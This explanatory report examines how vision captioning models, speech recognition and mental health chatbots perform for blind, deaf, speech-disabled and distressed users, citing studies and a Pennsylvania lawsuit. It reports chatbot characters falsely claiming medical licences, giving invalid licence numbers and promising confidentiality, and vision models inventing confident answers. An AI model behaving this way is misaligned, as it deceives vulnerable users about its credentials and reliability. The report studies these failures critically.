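ln(odds) = 4.11 − 2.78 × blur − 2.50 × framing − 2.01 × rotation + interaction terms

Each fault is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the interaction terms apply only when faults combine. With no faults, the odds are about 61 to 1, which is 98% accuracy. Blur alone lowers the odds by 94%, to about 3.8 to 1, but accuracy falls much less, to 79%.

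The formula predicts about 70% accuracy for photographs that are both blurred and badly framed. It would predict 24% if the two effects only added up, but an interaction term of +2.04 offsets much of the second fault's effect. Either fault alone therefore causes most of the drop in accuracy, so someone who fixes only one of the two may gain less than they hope.

Across all four models, blur lowered the odds of a correct caption by 88%, bad framing by 84% and rotation by 80%. The most damaging problem was rotation for Molmo, bad framing for Gemini, and blur for GPT-4.1 and Llama. If an app's maker switches models, different kinds of photograph may fail, and a user who has learned to work around the old failures would have to learn to work around the new ones.

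GPT-4.1 identified 99% of the products with rounded labels in clean photographs and 77% in flawed ones, about the same as for other products. Older reading aids did far worse on pill bottles, but the tasks are different. A model can name a tin of soup from its colours and logo without reading the directions, and some survey respondents still had trouble with instructions on eye-drop bottles.

### Plausible substitutes and missing details

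Some errors are too strange to do much harm, such as when a tool identified one respondent's green beans as spark plugs. Errors are more dangerous when the tool gets the general category right but the detail wrong. One tool identified tinned pears as peaches for a respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches. Other respondents reported that tools described garlic powder as turmeric and frozen shrimp as chicken, and gave medicines completely different names from those on the packet. Most shoppers own several tins that feel alike, so a wrong answer of this kind fits what the person expected to be holding.

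Respondents reported missing information more often than false information. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), the average rating was 3.8 for captions that were accurate but lacked something critical, 3.2 for inaccurate captions and 2.7 for completely invented ones. For example, a caption that says "granola bars" for peanut butter granola bars is accurate, but it could put someone with a peanut allergy in hospital.

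Garg and colleagues counted that kind of omission as an error when the missing detail was part of the product's variety. They could not reliably code ingredient lists or expiry dates from the photographs, so the 98% figure doesn't cover either. Yet 37% of their respondents relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to check for allergens.

### Why standard scores miss these errors

Researchers usually score captions automatically, by comparing them with human-written ones. BLEU, one of the oldest scores, measures how many of a caption's words and short phrases also appear in the human version. Suppose the human wrote "a can of sliced pears in juice". The caption "a can of sliced peaches in juice" matches on six of its seven words, while "tinned pears" matches on one of two. The first caption scores higher even though it names the wrong fruit, which could be dangerous. Other measures, such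 as CIDEr, give more weight to unusual words but still mainly measure similarity of wording. Some newer ones compare the caption with the image, but blur can distort that comparison.

The human captions may also be wrong. Garg and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' captions varied in detail and in whether they identified the product correctly, so the researchers wrote their own annotations.

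Using another AI model to grade answers doesn't yet solve the problem. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one of twelve kinds of failure in good responses to blind people's needs, then asked seven models to name the failure. The best, GPT-5.4, was right 52.6% of the time, even though each model could make two guesses. Omitted evidence was among the hardest failures to identify. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between its own answer and the reference answer, it consistently chose its own in 94.2% of pairs.

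A fair test needs a known right answer, which takes a long time to establish for blurred pictures. Four researchers spent more than three months annotating the flawed photographs for this study. This helps explain why earlier evaluations often put such photographs in an "other" category, excluded them from the analysis or left them for future research. Each choice was understandable, but together they removed many of the pictures for which blind people most need to know how well a tool performs.

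### Descriptions and follow-up questions

A model can be less accurate when answering questions about a photograph than when describing it, because a question requires a particular detail, while a description can leave details out. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants made 551 entries with the GPT-4o app in late 2024. The first, one-sentence description contained no hallucination in 91.8% of entries. But when participants asked questions answerable from the photograph, only 56.6% of the responses were fully correct and 22.2% contained false information. The app declined to answer in another 10.8% of cases.

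The app did worst when asked to read text or graphics. Of 156 such requests, it answered 34.6% with some false information, including wrong cooking times and dosages, and refused 17.9%. Other errors concerned things people can't easily check by touch. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it. The app said it didn't, but a friend could see that it did.

Two studies can seem to disagree because they count different errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues marked first descriptions down for false details but not for missing ones, while Garg and colleagues penalised both. "No hallucination in 92% of descriptions" is therefore a much weaker claim than "92% of products correctly identified".

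### When the picture doesn't hold the answer

A blind person may well ask what a parcel says when no parcel is in the picture, because they can't tell that it is out of frame. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation. The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, chose its tasks after surveying 106 people with visual impairments. It then wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had recorded. Some questions asked about an object's appearance or position, and others about things that weren't there.

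The seven open models in this part of the test correctly answered 56% to 78% of the questions about appearance and 46% to 64% of those about position. They scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on questions about absent items, where the right response was to say that the video didn't show enough. When asked what was written on a parcel that wasn't visible, one model answered "Amazon". LLaVA-Video had the best score on appearance and the worst on absent items, so a ranking by ordinary accuracy would have put the model most prone to inventing answers at the top.

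If 30% of a user's questions cannot be answered from the picture, roughly the share in VizWiz, and a model abstains on 18% of those, it would give unfounded answers to about a quarter of all questions (30% × 82%), before counting any errors on the rest. The two figures come from different material, and the models were small and are now old, so the calculation only illustrates how much the ability to abstain can matter.

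In an interview for Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Søgaard said that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The published results don't quite establish that, because they record whether models responded that they couldn't answer, not how confidence varied with difficulty. They do support his more basic point that standard tests rarely check whether a model can decline to answer. Telling the models to express doubt brought limited gains, and some then expressed doubt about questions they could have answered.

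### Other languages, cultures and assistive objects

Karamolegkou and colleagues also translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. PaliGemma was the most accurate model in English, but its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 16.9% on the translated questions, partly because models with this kind of drop often replied in English even when the question was in another language. Its training data included VizWiz material, which probably inflated its English score. Qwen2-VL held up best, but its accuracy still fell from 61.9% to 44.9%.

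In a set of 324 photographs reflecting 60 cultures, about a third of the captions from the two best models were accurate but generic. One caption described a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane on it as "an elegant coin" with a bird in flight, which wouldn't tell a blind user what the coin was worth.

The models were also poor at recognising assistive equipment. They identified 52% to 70% of everyday objects in video but only 21% to 44% of assistive ones, and one mistook a liquid level indicator, which beeps when a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup. Only one of eight models could read much braille from an image. Another model learned to read it well after further training on tens of thousands of examples, so the failure seems to come from what developers put in the training data rather than a limit of the technology.

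### Live video and crossing the street

Live video should help with framing, because a model can comment while the user moves the camera. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight blind and low-vision people use ChatGPT's video feature, released in December 2024, indoors and outdoors. The feature worked well when the scene was still. After guiding one participant to tilt a package away from the light, it read the label. It told another participant which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa.

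The AI tool did much worse once people moved. It gave no running description, so participants had to keep asking, and it got distances and positions wrong. It sometimes confirmed things that weren't true, and it asked blind users to check something visually even after they had explained that they couldn't see. Two researchers accompanied each participant and could intervene, which an ordinary user can't count on.

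*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos, mostly by visually impaired people. GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100 when it answered questions but 21.9 when it had to give warnings without being asked. It scored 8.7 on pedestrian lights and 6.0 on crosswalks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.7 on lights and 4.0 on crosswalks.

GPT-5's score of 8.7 reflects both whether a warning came within the right few seconds and whether it was correct, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 misread 91% of traffic lights. Late and missing warnings also lower the score, though for someone at a kerb they are about as bad as wrong ones. The researchers had to feed the video to GPT-5 frame by frame because it wasn't built to give warnings unprompted. Its score on questions may be too high, because GPT-5 marked the answers, including its own.

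### What has improved since these tests

These tools have improved a great deal. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' GPT-4o study, 92% of descriptions earned the top mark, compared with 32% in their similar earlier study of an older Microsoft captioning model. The definition of the top mark changed between the studies, so the true gain may be smaller, but users' satisfaction also rose, from 2.8 to 4.1 out of 5.

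Newer models have replaced nearly all of those described above, including GPT-5. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 and the Copenhagen study's open models date from 2024 and 2025, so their exact scores should not be used to describe a product sold in late 2026.

Vohra and Xu tested much newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, though not on blind people's photographs. The models rarely claimed to have read random codes that were too small to read. That is encouraging, but a model can plausibly fill in the rest of a half-visible brand name, which it can't do with a random code.

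Their second test, of 601 questions about small details in real photographs, is closer to everyday use. When the detail was lost, Claude and Gemini models both answered about half the time that they couldn't tell. Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude models in 5% to 9%. Every question offered "not enough detail to tell" as an option. A person asking about a tin doesn't offer that option, so the models might do worse in real conversations. Splitting the photograph into as many as nine enlarged pieces raised Claude's and Gemini's accuracy by 11 to 14.5 percentage points, and the user didn't have to do anything.

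Better models could eventually close the whole gap that Garg and colleagues found, because people could identify every product in their test. But no model can read a dose that the camera didn't capture. If only about half of medicine photographs are legible even to sighted people, the best possible model would need another picture for the other half.

### How makers' warnings compare with the evidence

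The evidence from 2024 and 2025 supports Be My Eyes' warning against using its AI for medicines, dosages or other safety issues, and newer models have not clearly made that warning obsolete. But in Garg and colleagues' survey, 45% said they relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read medicine labels, although several tools warn against it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told their participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Some still asked it to identify medicines and confirm doses, but they may have followed the advice by checking the answers elsewhere.

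Privacy probably explains some of this. In the survey, 56% said they would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, while 53% leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Reading a medicine label involves both concerns, and a warning to ask a person instead addresses safety but not privacy.

Food labels are a less obvious problem, but reading them was the most common use in the survey, with 69% relying mostly or almost always on AI alone. The warning's phrase "other safety issues" could cover a tin of fruit, but few people would read it that way unless someone in the house had an allergy. A warning that named allergens as well as medicines would better match the errors that users have reported.

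## How well do automatic captions and speech recognition serve deaf people and people with atypical speech?

Speech recognition software turns speech into text, which deaf and hard-of-hearing people read as captions. People whose speech strangers find hard to follow use the software to dictate, give commands or make themselves understood. A deaf reader often can't tell that a caption is wrong because they didn't hear the words. A speaker with cerebral palsy can usually see the mistake at once, but may have no other quick way to say what they meant. The best systems now make few errors on clear, standard speech but far more on the speech of some disabled people, and the usual measure of accuracy hides much of the difference.

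### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with one that a person has checked. It adds up the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and added words (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a nurse says, "You should not take these tablets before the scan on Friday, but you can eat and drink as normal today." A caption that gets any one of those 20 words wrong has a word error rate (WER) of 5%. Writing "those" for "these" misleads nobody, but writing "now" for "not" tells the patient to take the tablets.

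A transcript with a lower word error rate (WER) can be worse than one with a higher rate. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of someone asking "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise" (20% WER), while another wrote "how to spell exercise" (40% WER), which kept the meaning.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people a German video with about 135 words a minute. At that speed, even a 5% word error rate (WER) means about seven errors a minute. The viewers still found captions with 5% WER clearly easier to understand than captions with 10%, so WER is at least partly informative.

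Word error rate (WER) is a weak guide to how viewers rate automatic captions. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) asked 216 caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate clips from live television. For automatic captions, the correlation between a clip's WER and its average rating was −0.39, so WER accounted for about 15% of the variation in ratings. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2019), in *Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions*, developed a measure that gives more weight to errors in important words. A successor to that measure did no better than WER in the television study (−0.29).

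### Error rates for different speakers

*Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's recogniser had reached a word error rate of 5% by 2017. The best systems on a public leaderboard now average about 4.4%, with about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). Products vary more, with error rates from 5% to 24% across nine systems tested on 90 realistic English recordings in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025).

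An accent alone can raise the error rate. Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper model, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents. The recordings were clear and had one voice each, but errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most of the wrong words changed the meaning, as when "music or radio" became "music already". The researchers counted a run of wrong words as one error, so the usual formula would probably give a slightly higher rate.

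Dysarthria has a much larger effect. It is a disorder in which a person has poor control of the muscles used in speaking, and its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis). Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, gave eight commercial services 732 recordings from a research collection called TORGO:

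| Severity | Speakers | Recordings | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

GPT-4o was the most accurate service for mild dysarthria but got 60% of the words wrong for severe dysarthria, partly because it sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech word for word reduced the error rate to 53%. Product names were also an unreliable guide to accuracy, since Deepgram's medical recogniser did slightly worse on moderate dysarthria than its ordinary one (24% of words wrong, compared with 22%).

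Eight speakers is a very small sample, and the severity labels are rough, since two people in the severe group had average rates of 49% and 78%. The test also left out one- and two-word commands, which many people use to control lights and doors. The results describe the services as they were in September 2025, and their makers have probably updated them since.

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois has collected far more speech. Its 2025 challenge used about 415 hours from 524 people, roughly three-quarters of it from people with Parkinson's. Zheng and colleagues tested the entries on 50 people whose voices were not in the training data. Without extra training, Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 17.8%, and the newer large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. The winning team trained an NVIDIA model on the project's recordings and reached 8.1%. Much of the gap therefore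 seems to come from training data, so developers can narrow it.

Even the best-performing system's results varied widely among speakers with Parkinson's. Its mean error rate for them was 9.6%, but the standard deviation was 14 percentage points, so some speakers must have had error rates far above the mean.

For people who stutter, a speech recognizer's measured accuracy depends on whether the transcript should include repetitions. Someone dictating an email wants only the intended words, while a speech therapist wants every repetition. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 open models both ways on 3,430 samples of stuttered speech. NVIDIA's Canary was best at the intended words, with a word error rate of 13.9%, but its error rate was 22% when the transcript had to include repetitions. Another NVIDIA model was best at the full wording (17.2%) but only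 fifth at the intended words (27.4%). A claim of accuracy "for stuttering" therefore means little unless the seller says which kind of transcript the model was scored against.

Deaf people who speak also get mixed results. DeVries and colleagues recruited 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to try different ways of giving commands to Amazon's Alexa. Seven already spoke to a voice assistant at home. When asked for their impressions of how often it understood them, one said all of the time, two said more than half, and two said less than half. In *EvolveCaptions*, Wu and Jain (2025) measured a median word error rate of 49.5% when 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud, but the study used one of the smallest Whisper models, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

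There is much less evidence about the synthetic voices of communication devices, which some people use in place of speech. While preparing their study, DeVries and colleagues noticed that Alexa did not respond to a robotic voice saying its wake word, so they had to record a human one. A participant in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing some of these devices, but neither observation includes an error rate.

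Training a recogniser on one person's voice can help a great deal. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, trained Whisper large-v3 on a few hundred recordings of himself, and its word error rate (WER) on 100 of his new utterances fell from 30% to 12% (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). Wu and Jain's participants recorded about five minutes of speech each, and their median WER fell to 34.5%, which is still about one error for every three words. Some found the recording tiring.

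### Invented sentences

Besides mishearing words, Whisper has produced whole sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues documented this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) summarises their results: about 1% of transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were explicitly harmful, or roughly one harmful transcript in 260. Some of the harmful inventions described violence, some made false associations, and others implied false authority.

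Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, especially in recordings with long stretches without speech. It predicts each word partly from the sound and partly from the words it has already written. During a long pause it has very little sound to use, but it can still continue with a plausible sentence. People who pause to find a word are therefore more exposed to the problem. WER is also a poor way to detect invented text, because it divides by the number of words spoken and so is undefined for a clip that contains only silence.

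Later studies confirm the weakness but report different rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found a rate of 86.9% on their own clips and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The rates probably differ because the tests used different clips. Neither rate measures how often Whisper invents text in an ordinary conversation, where most of the audio is speech.

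Some versions do better on the original recordings. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful inventions on the AphasiaBank files, although the model repeated itself on ten of them until its developers filtered out implausibly short words. But unclear speech, like silence, can cause problems. Harrington and colleagues' recordings contained 69 passages that the researchers couldn't make out after repeated listening. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without showing that anything was missing.

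### Why wrong captions can look right

One speaker in Toyin and colleagues' test said "you're you're you're a bully". A model that works mostly from the sound at each moment transcribed this as "you your your bolly", which is obviously garbled. Canary, which also uses the surrounding words, produced "you're bullied", which is grammatical but changes the person addressed from bully to victim. Canary had the best overall score for intended words, but its error here was harder to notice.

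One of Wu and Jain's participants had seen the same behaviour in everyday captions, and said the software sometimes changed his word "because it doesn't fit the context".

Punctuation and capital letters add to the effect by making a caption look edited, but the software supplies them whether or not the words are right. Leaving them out would be a poor remedy because it would make captions harder to read. The deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in the German study rated the importance of punctuation 5.5 out of 7, not far below accuracy at 6.2.

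### Marking doubtful words

Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score, so captions could instead underline words with low scores. But the scores are not very good at finding errors. In Kuhn and colleagues' test of nine systems, only about half of the flagged words were wrong, and about half of the errors were not flagged. If a 100-word caption had eight wrong words, a typical system might underline four of them along with four correct words, and leave the other four errors unmarked.

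Live captions would probably do worse, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text. Missing words have no score, so underlining can't show that a "not" was dropped.

The same researchers asked 36 hearing people to correct transcripts while listening to the speech. They removed 47% of the errors when no words were marked, 48% when the software marked some words, and 45% when it marked more. These differences are too small to show that the marks helped or hurt.

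Deaf readers have liked the idea of marked captions more than they have liked reading them. In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017), 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched simulated business meetings with underlined, italic, bold yellow or plain captions, and 86.4% of them preferred the plain ones. The most common complaint was that the marks were distracting, since a reader in a meeting also has to watch the other person. Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were the same.

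This last effect may not be a fault. The captions had a word error rate of 23%, and people reading the unmarked ones may have trusted them too much. The study mainly measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the marks helped anyone avoid a mistake. Captions have also improved since 2017, so they would now have fewer marks and perhaps be less distracting.

Design might help a little. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*, a 2025 project, deaf and hard-of-hearing students who helped design the captions preferred the red squiggly line they knew from word processors. But a similar line didn't help the hearing editors. An app could keep the marks out of the live captions and show them on request, or in a transcript after the meeting. It could also write "[unclear]" when it detects speech it can't transcribe, so that a deaf reader at least knows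 somebody spoke.

### Delay, and the comparison with human captioners

Live captions trade delay against accuracy. If the software waits for the end of a phrase, it can use the later words to interpret the earlier ones, but the reader falls behind the conversation. If it writes at once, it has to guess and may then rewrite the line while someone is reading it.

Human captioners face the same choice. They type on a stenography machine or repeat the speech clearly into a recogniser trained for the job, and both methods take time. Thompson and colleagues compared the captions that US channels had broadcast with automatic ones from AppTek, a company that supplies broadcasters. People probably made most of the broadcast captions, though the researchers couldn't confirm it. Viewers saw each kind both in time with the sound and with a typical delay:

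| Measure | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Average WER | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Average NER score (98 or more is good) | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Clips scoring 98 or more | 11 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Viewers' rating in time with the sound (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Viewers' rating with delay (1–7) | 3.7 (usually 7–12 seconds) | 4.8 (about 2 seconds) |

The broadcast captions had twice the word error rate of the other captions, but viewers rated the two kinds about equally when they were shown without delay. Many of the broadcast errors were omissions. A company could truthfully advertise captions with half the word errors of the broadcast captions, but its customers would be wrong to expect them to seem twice as good.

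The automatic captions were clearly ahead when shown with their usual delays. Hard-of-hearing viewers, who often listen as well as read, were especially critical of late captions. But one deaf or hard-of-hearing person in Hanuschock and Silverman's survey would accept slower captions for better quality, and 64% of all caption users in the survey thought human captions were better.

This comparison covers television, where many of the speakers are professionals, so it doesn't show that software can replace a human captioner for someone with severe dysarthria. Condado's friends and family understand him with little trouble because they have years of practice, and a captioner who knows a speaker may have the same advantage.

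Automatic captions are cheaper and easier to get than human ones. Trained live captioners are scarce and expensive, and even for recorded video, human captions cost around $1 a minute in 2017, according to *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017). Common video-call software has automatic captions built in, and for a quick talk with a colleague, the realistic alternative is often no captions.

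People can also correct automatic captions as they appear. In the German study by Kuhn and colleagues, groups of three untrained volunteers cut the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. But the volunteers answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched it. A student who corrects captions for a deaf classmate may therefore miss part of the lecture.

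### What official rules require

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission requires television captions to be accurate and timely, but it has not adopted a numerical measure of quality. The National Association of the Deaf has asked for a formal ruling to address problems with accuracy, timing and completeness.

Regulators in the UK and Canada have adopted the NER score. Trained evaluators compare the captions with the video and grade each error by how serious it is, so a reversed instruction lowers the score more than a wrong article. They also count punctuation errors and missing speaker names, which WER ignores. Thompson and colleagues found that NER matched viewers' ratings of automatic captions about as weakly as WER did (0.38), so a pass mark of 98 would not guarantee captions that deaf viewers find good.

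NER scoring takes a lot of skilled work. It is practical for a sample of broadcasts but hardly for a medical appointment or a seminar, so a deaf person in those settings is unlikely to have any measurement of how accurate the captions are.

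## Do mental health chatbots do what their makers say?

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some chatbots are built for this purpose and designed around a method of therapy. General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about anything and have far more users than these. Character.AI, a role-playing platform with about 20 million monthly users, lets people create characters, many of them "therapists", for others to talk to.

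Mental health chatbots can give the impression that they are qualified therapists, that they reduce symptoms, and that they are safe in a crisis. Marketing tends to combine these claims, but each needs its own evidence. Anyone can check a licence in a public register, but showing that a bot reduces symptoms takes a randomised trial. Safety in a crisis depends on how the bot replies to a small number of users, and average results can completely hide those replies. For example, a bot could ease most users' depression and still give dangerous advice to one in a thousand.

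On current evidence, claims that mental health chatbots hold a licence are false. Trials have found modest short-term benefits for some adults. There is little evidence on how the chatbots perform in crises, and most of it is discouraging.

### Characters that claim a licence

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked the FTC, and the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state, to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Their complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), describes their conversations with some of these characters. The most popular therapist character on Character.AI, with 46 million interactions, claimed two counselling credentials but refused to give a licence number, falsely saying that professional ethics forbade it. A Meta character claimed licences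 in 36 jurisdictions, including Washington DC, New York and Maryland.

The groups also created their own "Trauma therapist" chatbot on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The chatbot told them it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number, which they could not find in the state's register.

Neither the company nor the character's creator had written the licence number. A language model playing a therapist produces what a therapist would plausibly say next, and a therapist who is asked for a licence number usually gives one. Much the same behaviour leads an AI tool to identify a half-visible soft drink as a Pepsi. Developers can evidently prevent these false claims, because ChatGPT did not claim to have a licence or offer confidentiality when the groups tested it.

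The problem was still there seven months later. In *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked their medication, and had one long conversation with each of five popular Character.AI characters: four therapists and a psychiatrist. One character claimed to be licensed. All five promised confidentiality, although the company's terms let it use and commercialise what people type. People who believe that promise may disclose things they would otherwise keep private, and they cannot tell from the conversation that it is untrue.

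Character.AI displays warnings. When a user opened one of these characters, a notice read "This is not a real person or licensed professional", but it disappeared once the conversation began. A reminder to treat everything as fiction stayed on the screen under the text box. But one character's profile described it as "a licensed therapist". Users had to decide which statement to believe, and the false one came in direct reply to their question.

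Five conversations by one tester can't show how often this happens. But a person could find such a character by typing "therapist" into the search box, even though the company's rules forbid characters that give medical advice.

### Pennsylvania's lawsuit

Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI on 1 May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor". When he asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid licence number, PS306189.

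The state doesn't have to prove that Emilie hurt anyone, because its Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence of injury. That makes this case much simpler than one about a death. The difficult question is whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor.

PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026) reports that the state also wanted a preliminary injunction, which would restrict the company before a full hearing. Character.AI declined to comment on the suit but told the Associated Press that its site informs users that the characters are not real people and that what they say "should be treated as fiction".

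That reply is somewhat persuasive for a site where people also talk to historical figures and cartoon villains. It is weaker for Emilie, because a user who sincerely asks whether a doctor is licensed is no longer role-playing, and the software answered as if they still were.

By October 2026 Character.AI was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a business reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that state attorneys general asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of the company's data. Those data include conversations that characters had told users were confidential. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its health and safety laws, so Pennsylvania's case could continue. No ruling has been reported on whether the company broke the law with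 its Emilie character.

The problem also goes beyond one company. Reporters from Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, got chatbots on five websites to say they held Pennsylvania medical licences (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*).

### Therabot and the 51% figure

Purpose-built bots have much better evidence. Researchers at Dartmouth College began developing Therabot in 2019, with regular advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, and trained it on conversations based on established therapy methods. They then ran a randomised trial of 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. The 106 people in the Therabot group were prompted to use it for four weeks and could still start conversations with it for another four. The other 104 had no access during the trial.

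Dartmouth announced the results in March 2025 in *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. The announcement led with the findings that symptoms fell by 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in people at risk of eating disorders.

Those percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include every reason why someone might feel better after eight weeks. Depression often eases without treatment. People also tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have drifted back towards their usual state anyway. This is called regression to the mean. To remove such effects, researchers subtract the change in a control group:

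treatment effect = change in the chatbot group − change in the control group

In an invented example, a chatbot group and a control group both start with an average depression score of 16. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 8 and the control group averages 12. The chatbot group's score has fallen by 50%, or eight points, but four of those points would have been lost without the chatbot. The treatment effect is the other four points, or 25% of the starting score. If the control group had stayed at 16, the same 50% fall would have reflected a treatment effect of eight points.

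The trial had the control group needed for this calculation, but the announcement doesn't include how far that group's depression or anxiety fell, so readers can't tell which of these situations is closer to the truth. It reports that the eating disorder group improved significantly more than its controls, but not by how much.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, went further and called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The comparison might be right, but the trial could not test it because it assigned nobody to a human therapist. Jacobson was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill and may have had different reasons for taking part.

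In the same announcement, Michael Heinz, the study's first author, also cautioned that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. A reader who sees only the headline numbers and the phrase "gold-standard" will believe a stronger claim than the researchers' own advice supports. The simplified version also spreads easily. Even Hengesbach and Winters, who are highly critical of chatbots, say only that the trial's participants reported fewer symptoms.

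### What a waiting list can and can't show

In many therapy trials, the control group is on a waiting list. A computer randomly assigns people to start treatment now or later, and everyone fills in the same questionnaires. Random assignment should make the two groups similar on average, so a difference between them at the end is good evidence that starting treatment had an effect.

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list is weaker evidence about the chatbot's therapeutic content. People who get a new app may expect to improve, and they spend time reflecting on their problems, which might help even if they did it in a notebook. Some people who know they are on a waiting list may put off seeking other help. A treatment can therefore look better in a trial with a waiting list than in one that gives the control group something else to do.

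This kind of control is still useful in practice, because for many people the alternative to a chatbot is waiting. But it doesn't support a claim that a chatbot matches a therapist, which would require a control group treated by therapists.

### The trial in which a chatbot beat group therapy

In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to an AI platform (336), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). After 12 weeks, anxiety scores on a 0-to-21 questionnaire had fallen by 2.17 points more in the AI group than in the group therapy group. The 95% confidence interval was 1.67 to 2.67, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

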